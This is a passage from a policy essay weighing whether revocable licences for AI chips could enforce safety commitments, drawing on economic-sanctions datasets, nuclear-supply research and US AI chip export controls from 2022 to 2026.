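The older and better-known dataset comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), whose third edition covers 174 case studies. Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed* extends the record to 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014 and counts about a third as successes, meaning that the sender achieved at least part of its aim and the sanctions contributed substantially to that result.

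The political scientist Robert Pape thinks this standard is far too generous. His *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only 5. Military force had settled 18 of the others. In 8 there was no evidence that the target had made the concession, 6 were not economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear.

| Source | What counts as success | Successes | Cases | Rate |
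|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan and colleagues | Target gives in at least partly | 384 | 1,412 | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | The same, plus negotiated settlements | 576 | 1,412 | 41% |
| Morgan and colleagues | The same, known outcomes only | 576 | 1,024 | 56% |
| Hufbauer | Aim partly achieved, with substantial help from sanctions | 76 | 224 | 34% |
| Pape | Concession made, without force | 5 | 115 | 4% |
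| Saunders and colleagues, citing Miller | Nuclear programme already under way stops | 3 | 22 | 14% |

Pape and Hufbauer disagree largely because they ask different questions. Hufbauer asks whether sanctions helped, perhaps alongside troops or the threat of them, while Pape asks whether sanctions work alone. Pape's test is closer to the case of a supplier enforcing a compute licence, because the supplier would probably have no military threat to add. But his count has the same selection problem as any other study of sanctions that governments imposed, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of how many breaches a credible threat prevents.

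Pape also separates sanctions, which are meant to change a government's decisions, from economic warfare, which is meant to weaken it. Withholding chips could do either. If a cut-off slows a rival's AI development by two years, it succeeds as economic warfare even if the rival never changes its policy. A supplier enforcing a safety commitment needs the recipient to change its behaviour, so evidence that chip controls slow a rival down doesn't show that they could make the rival keep a commitment.

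Within Hufbauer's totals, success rates vary widely with the sender's aim and its earlier relations with the target. Since 1970, senders seeking modest changes, such as the release of a political prisoner, have succeeded in 16 of 35 episodes, or 46%. For the most ambitious aims, such as ending a military adventure or weakening an army, they succeeded in 15 of 53, or 28% (not 22%, as Hufbauer reports). Sanctions succeeded in 46% of episodes where the two sides had been friendly beforehand and 18% where they had been hostile. Most of the successes against hostile states also involved force or the threat of it.

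When the United States acted alone, it succeeded in 10 of 19 episodes before 1970 but only 11 of 54 since. Even so, Hufbauer doubts that a larger coalition is always better, because members often weaken the measures to reach agreement. Hufbauer also advises senders to impose their harshest measures at once, since gradual pressure gives the target time to rally support at home. This advice counts against the smaller cuts that made a threat more credible in the earlier calculation. A supplier might have to choose between a partial revocation it is willing to carry out and a full one that would work.

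### Does supplying technology help or hinder a breach?

Researchers have argued over whether civil nuclear trade gave suppliers leverage or made it easier for their customers to build a bomb.

Fuhrmann found that countries that had signed more agreements to receive peaceful nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Civil help trains scientists and provides equipment, which makes a weapons programme cheaper to start. Christoph Bluth and colleagues challenged this conclusion in a published exchange. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign the agreements, which complicates any such study.

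Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) uses a narrower measure: whether a country had a power reactor running or under construction. Countries that did were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight countries had such programmes by 2009 and never sought a bomb. Of the 17 countries that sought one after 1954, only five had begun their energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor operating.

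Miller's explanation fits the compliance condition closely. An energy programme raises p because it brings inspectors, foreign contractors and buildings that spies can watch. It also raises V because sanctions could cut off the fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

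Iraq shows what a supplier can miss when there is no such programme. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme and expected that Iraq would need to buy a reactor from abroad to build a bomb by the 1990s.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. The CIRUS reactor behind India's 1974 test, for example, came from foreign cooperation, but it doesn't count as an energy programme in Miller's data because it was a research reactor. Rebecca Davis Gibbons studied a different outcome, membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argues that nuclear assistance gave suppliers leverage to bring countries in. According to a later book, discussed in a roundtable by Amadae, Miller and colleagues, much of the treaty system's success is due to American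 leadership, and the system could collapse if American dominance fades.

Fuhrmann's concern is probably more serious for compute than for reactors. A country with a power reactor still needs a reprocessing or enrichment plant to make a bomb, but the chips that run a hospital's software may also be able to train a forbidden model. Miller's argument works best for compute that the supplier can watch and interrupt, such as rented machines, and is much weaker for exported chips that nobody inspects.

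### Applying the results to compute

Most sanctions in the general datasets restricted ordinary trade or aid, which the target could often replace from elsewhere. Their success rates may therefore understate what a chip supplier could achieve while it has no close rival. Nuclear fuel is a better comparison in this respect, but only for the period before rival suppliers appeared.

The high stakes, however, suggest a lower success rate. A promise to stop frontier training is closer to the aims Hufbauer classes as ambitious than to modest ones such as freeing a prisoner, and nearly half the cases in TIES are purely trade disputes. For a smaller commitment, such as reporting large training runs, the success rates for modest aims are a better guide.

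China is an even more unusual target. In most of Hufbauer's episodes, the target was much smaller than the sender, and Hufbauer notes that neither China nor the Soviet Union gave way to Western sanctions. TIES does include great powers. The United States was the most frequent target, with 103 cases, and China accounts for 3.2% of the total, or about 45. But changing a tariff under pressure is a far smaller concession than abandoning a lead in AI. Unlike China, the states that were deterred in Miller's study depended on the United States for aid or protection.

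The evidence is also old. The data in Miller's 2014 study end in 2000, and the TIES data end in 2005. Early and Cilizoglu point out in *Economic Sanctions in Flux* that most findings come from twentieth-century cases, and that governments now use sanctions quite differently.

Finally, researchers can usually tell in hindsight whether a country built a reprocessing plant or tested a bomb, but they may never learn whether a company hid a training run or falsified a safety test. In the opening example, 80 states complied and 20 did not. If inspectors had found only half of the breaches, the records would list 90 states as compliant, and the threat would look more effective than it was. A future study of compute licences could therefore easily overstate deterrence, whereas studies of imposed sanctions tend to understate it.

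## What AI chip licensing has shown since 2022

American export licensing offers far fewer cases than the sanctions datasets, but they involve the goods a compute licence would cover. Since October 2022 the US government has imposed, relaxed, restored and abolished licence requirements for AI chips, sometimes for the same product within a few months. Morrison Foerster, an international law firm, describes a long-term tightening "in fits and starts". A state offered a compute licence would study this record first, because the same US offices would probably run the scheme.

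### The United Arab Emirates

The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for the United Arab Emirates in 2023, mainly because officials feared that Chinese companies would end up using them. The officials worried most about G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, which had Chinese suppliers and investments. In December 2023 its chief executive told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. G42's investment arm then sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42.

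The G42 case is the best evidence so far that control over chips can change what a recipient does, though Microsoft's money and the Emirates' wider ties to Washington also gave G42 reasons to comply. The threat was also well suited to enforcing this demand. Shareholdings and data-centre equipment are fairly easy to check, so p was high. G42 gave up suppliers it could replace, so g, its gain from refusing, was small. A promise to stop a frontier training run would be harder to check and would require giving up much more.

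The next conditions concerned investment and security. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments reached a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In October Bloomberg reported that American officials had approved the first sales under the agreement after the Emirates made plans to invest an equal sum in the United States. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. American officials were thus approving sales in instalments and could still refuse later ones.

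In July 2026, the United States dropped its AI chip licence requirement for the Emirati government and approved companies, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. The Commerce Department cited decades of cooperation against Iran and the Emirates' help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. It added that the Emirates were the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and had invested over $1 trillion in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected, citing reported concerns about diversion to China and an Emirati royal's stake in a Trump family cryptocurrency company.

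When G42 needed a licence, officials who doubted the company could argue against approval. A former Commerce official cited by Freifeld said that dropping the licences would leave no room for that debate. To cut the Emirates off, Washington would now have to write a new restriction against an ally that had just helped it in a war. The Emirates will want each new generation of chips, so V is still large, but q has probably fallen.

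### China: the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just within the US export limits of October 2023, so it could sell the chip to China without a licence. In April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need one, though Chinese buyers had broken no condition. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use.

In July the US government said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the decision was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, whose export China had restricted. A later arrangement gave the US government 15% of the revenue but also placed no conditions on the buyers. China regained access to the H20 by withholding something American factories needed, without making any promise about AI. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the power to retaliate protects access better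 than good behaviour does.

Beijing then made little use of the access it had won. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, and officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia reported about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025, less than 1% of the $8 billion in sales it had expected to lose in one quarter because of the April restriction.

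In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes the rule that followed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would judge applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. A 25% tariff would apply, and sales to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

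The conditions printed in the Federal Register (2026) were mostly about who would use the chips. The buyer had to screen its customers to keep out prohibited users. The applicant had to list remote users in China, Russia and six other places, as well as users whose parent companies were based there. Before each shipment left the United States, an independent laboratory had to confirm that the chips matched the application. Nobody had to test the models that customers would train on the chips. Still, a list of remote users would help a safety inspector, who would otherwise struggle to find out whose training run a data centre was hosting.

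Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officers had been told not to let H200s in, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch. Chinese companies valued American chips enough to smuggle and rent them, but their government also wanted a protected market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. A safety commitment would come from the government, so the V in the compliance condition would be the government's valuation, which seems lower than the companies'. Beijing may also have been bargaining, because a buyer who looks indifferent tends to get better terms.

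### Foreign-owned chip factories in China

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan own chip factories in China that depend on American tools. When the United States restricted those tools in October 2022, it gave the companies temporary exemptions. It later replaced these with open-ended permission, called "validated end-user" status.

In August and September 2025 the Commerce Department withdrew that status, effective 31 December. It said it would license the tools needed to run the existing factories but did not intend to license expansion or better technology. It argued that the old arrangement had disadvantaged American manufacturers, and did not accuse any of the three companies of breaking a condition. Samsung and SK Hynix received annual licences for 2026, which Introl says introduced yearly uncertainty about their shipments, and TSMC received one for its factory in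 Nanjing.

This is the closest real example of a licence that lapses unless the supplier renews it. The companies had already spent billions of dollars on the buildings and machines, so the change is also a case of hold-up, where one party imposes new terms after the other has made an investment it can't easily recover. If the chance of a wrongful refusal is 2% a year, a factory has an 82% chance of getting through ten annual renewals without one. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 35%.

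The supplier granted the first renewals, and had good reason to. These factories make a substantial share of the world's memory chips, so closing them would have raised prices for American buyers as well. That risk probably protected the owners more than the wording of their licences did. A state whose data centres serve only its own citizens would not have this protection.

### The diffusion rule

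In January 2025, during the last week of the Biden administration, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Close allies kept largely unrestricted access. Most other countries got a quota worth about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and embargoed countries such as China got nothing.

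The quota system rewarded companies and governments for good conduct. To get a special authorisation, a company had to meet standards for protecting its data centres. According to BIS, an authorised company would get its own allocation in the host country, and its chips would no longer count against the national quota. A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. As an invented example, suppose each block of 50,000 chips was worth 50 to a country, so that signing raised the value of its access from 50 to 100. If p × q was 0.4, the threat of losing all access would then deter a breach worth up to 40, compared with 20 before.

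*Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a trade-law summary, describes the recipients as those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". "Safety" mostly meant preventing theft and diversion. Even so, the rule had many of the mechanisms a compute licence would need, including quotas, audited companies and more chips for governments that made commitments. A later administration could have added limits on training to the conditions.

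Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Days before that date, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Formal repeal took another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster says that in the meantime it was unclear which parts remained valid. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether companies would have complied or whether it would have worked. It does show that a government can abandon a worldwide licensing system four months after creating it, before anyone has violated it.

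### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this to BIS guidance from January 2009, confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. In early 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring remote access under export controls, but the bill did not become law.

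BIS then acted on its own authority. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, if the exporter knows of such customers. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence, so BIS is claiming legal authority over chips that have already been delivered.

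The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, as assumed earlier, 760 chips would take about 38 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the legal maximum in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold would therefore catch anyone renting chips for a frontier training run, but it is too high to enforce the strictest proposals.

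Several data centres count as one only if they are networked to share work, so a Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Training a single large model across them would be slow and awkward, but the company could still use the chips to run experiments or serve customers.

Data centres that already had Chinese customers above the threshold got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions". The sanction BIS named for continuing without a licence is therefore the loss of new chips, which an operator that has all the chips it needs can ignore more easily than one that is still expanding. BIS also has other penalties for breaking export rules.

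Two features of the rule would be useful in a safety licence. First, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, because it considered them less of a security threat. The exemption makes a legal distinction between uses of the same chip, although BIS will have to rely mainly on operators' own checks to enforce it. Second, BIS warned governments as well as companies. It said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Graduated penalties are easier to carry out than a single drastic one, as the earlier calculation of partial cuts suggested.

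The rule's stated purpose was to stop foreign companies from using American chips to train models that could support weapons development, cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. Some of these dangers also worry AI safety researchers. But the rule treats customers differently according to where they are headquartered. A Chinese laboratory that tests its models thoroughly is guaranteed nothing in return, though BIS could in principle count the testing in its favour when deciding case by case.

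China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The US released the rule despite the upcoming summit in Shenzhen, which counts against the view that it always backs down when China might retaliate.

### Who decides in Washington

In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Apparently, other offices that wanted to act faster had overruled BIS, which would normally decide whether to revoke an export licence.

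The quarrel was partly over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China, which it denies. According to the official account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company's premises with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

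On 23 November 2026, seventeen months after the inspection, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. BIS will by default refuse licences to sell to these companies. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before, so the main effect was probably to cut Megaspeed off from other sellers.

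Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly blamed Lutnick for the delay. "Many other departments were pushing for this, and Commerce had the pen," he said, as quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). President Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. Adding a company to the list takes only a majority of the departments on the committee, while removing one takes unanimity. But if Bessent is right, a majority is of little use when the department that drafts the listing doesn't want to proceed.

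The government may also have waited because a public listing could have disturbed the criminal investigation. Nobody outside it can tell how much each reason contributed, and a recipient watching from abroad would see the same seventeen-month delay either way.

Under Fearon's condition, with the invented payoffs used earlier, a response that takes seventeen months deters only a state that discounts the future at less than 36% a year. A government that expects the AI race to end within two or three years might well have a higher discount rate.

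Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that listing Megaspeed would stop AI chip sales to it, because BIS had left out a footnote that usually extends such bans to goods made abroad with American technology. BIS replied that other rules already covered chips made abroad and that any export to Megaspeed was now illegal. McGuire may be wrong about the law, but a threat is less convincing when experts dispute what the supplier has done.

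Some members of Congress want to take part of the decision away from the executive. One bill, proposed a few days before the listing, would have given Commerce 30 days to decide on Megaspeed. Another would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. Giving another body the power to block a licence raises q, as the South Korean reactor loan showed. It also raises e, because Congress could block a licence for a recipient that had kept its commitments.

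### Nvidia halts shipments to South-East Asia

The November rule also required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents were exempt if their suppliers filed reports. Shipments already on the way could qualify for a 30-day grace period.

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) relays the report that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro had told buyers their orders would not arrive. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

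BIS had said it would consider applications case by case and had not ordered a halt. But a chipmaker risks penalties if it ships to the wrong customer and loses only some time if it waits, so honest buyers lost access along with suspect ones. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of two models in June 2026 had the same effect. Even if a supplier state intends a narrow restriction, the recipient's access also depends on how cautiously companies carry it out.

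The effects soon spread beyond chip sales. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that banks had halted about $500 million in loans to Aolani, a cloud company. One executive told the newspaper that there was no guidance on how to apply for a licence. CNBC found more Nvidia chips listed for resale after BIS announced the rule. Resale helps buyers who have lost their deliveries but makes chips harder to trace.

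### Safety conditions and installed chips

None of the published rules or announcements in these cases made access to chips depend on how safely the recipient developed AI. The conditions concerned diversion, military use, ties to China, data-centre security, investment in the United States and supplies for American customers. Licences are confidential under US law, so one could contain a safety clause that outsiders have never seen. But a secret clause would do little to reassure third countries or show them what happens to a state that breaks it.

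Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42 may have come closest to tying chip access to AI safety commitments. The two companies gave the US and UAE governments assurances about secure and responsible AI. Those assurances covered the companies' conduct, and neither government published a rule for cutting off chips if a model failed a safety test. The licence requirement that led Anthropic to withdraw its models gave foreign users no way to obtain access by honouring a commitment.

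There is also no public sign in these cases that the US government made anyone switch off installed chips. It passed up one clear opportunity in May 2026, when BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, wherever they were, needed licences for advanced chips. Some companies had apparently been unsure of this since BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule. BIS then added that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice".

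Leaving the data centres running was probably sensible, because shutting them would have hurt customers who had relied on unclear rules. It also fits the supplier's incentives, because stopping chips already in use provokes more retaliation than cancelling an order. But it means the most powerful form of revocation is still untried. We can learn little from export licences about how a recipient, or the supplier's own government, would behave if an operating licence expired and a working data centre stopped.

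### Detection, willingness and assurance

The cases are most informative about assurance. The table lists five times the United States took away or narrowed access that buyers were using or could have used.

| Change | Notice | Had the holder broken a condition? | Who bore most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 needs a licence, April 2025 | None | No | Nvidia and Chinese buyers |
| Factories in China lose open-ended permission, 2025 | About four months | No | Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC |
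| Chips for five more countries need a licence, November 2026 | Three days | Risk attributed to the country | Data-centre companies and their lenders |
| Overseas data centres need a licence to serve Chinese companies, November 2026 | 90 days for existing services | Not in general | Operators and their Chinese customers |
| Megaspeed blacklisted, November 2026 | None | Suspected, not established | Megaspeed |

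Only the last case in the table targeted particular companies because of their suspected conduct. In the other four, buyers lost access, or had to ask for it again, because American policy had changed. These are the best-known cases, and BIS must also have made many unpublicised refusals and renewals, so the table does not establish a one-in-five rate. But a foreign government planning a data centre will hear about the well-known cases too, and they suggest a high e.

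Some of these changes would have been less alarming under an agreement that set out the grounds for revocation. The United States granted the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC permissions under its own regulations, which it could rewrite alone. Under a treaty, a supplier that changed the terms would at least be clearly in breach. The 1963 Tarapur agreement provided that, but Congress still changed the terms.

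The United States seems more willing to revoke licences than the Megaspeed delay alone suggests. It has repeatedly restricted American companies' sales worth billions of dollars, but has found it harder to keep restrictions in place when the target could retaliate. It allowed H20 sales again after a few months, when China could withhold magnets, while the licensing changes for its Korean and Taiwanese allies' factories stayed in force. A recipient would therefore estimate q from its own power to retaliate, and China's estimate would be lower than Malaysia's.

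The Megaspeed case is a discouraging example of detection. More than two years after the investigation began, the government was still describing a risk of diversion. Investigators were looking for physical chips with a known seller, which should be easier to trace than a training run hidden among ordinary work. Their slow progress suggests that the probability of detection, p, would be low for breaches that leave no public trace, unless a safety agreement gave inspectors better access than export officials have. The customer lists that BIS now demands would help with detection.

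Most of this record does not show whether a revocable compute licence would influence China, because China could not keep its access to chips by behaving well. The American limits depended on the chip's performance, the buyer's nationality and the state of the trade talks. The United States has never offered China a steady supply of chips in return for a limit on training, so nobody has seen how China would respond.

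The February 2027 deadline for overseas data centres will be a partial test. If BIS refuses the licences and the operators close their Chinese customers' accounts, the United States will have withdrawn compute that companies were already using. If the operators keep those customers and go without new chips, their choice will give a clearer idea of how much the next generation of chips is worth to an operator whose data centre is already full.
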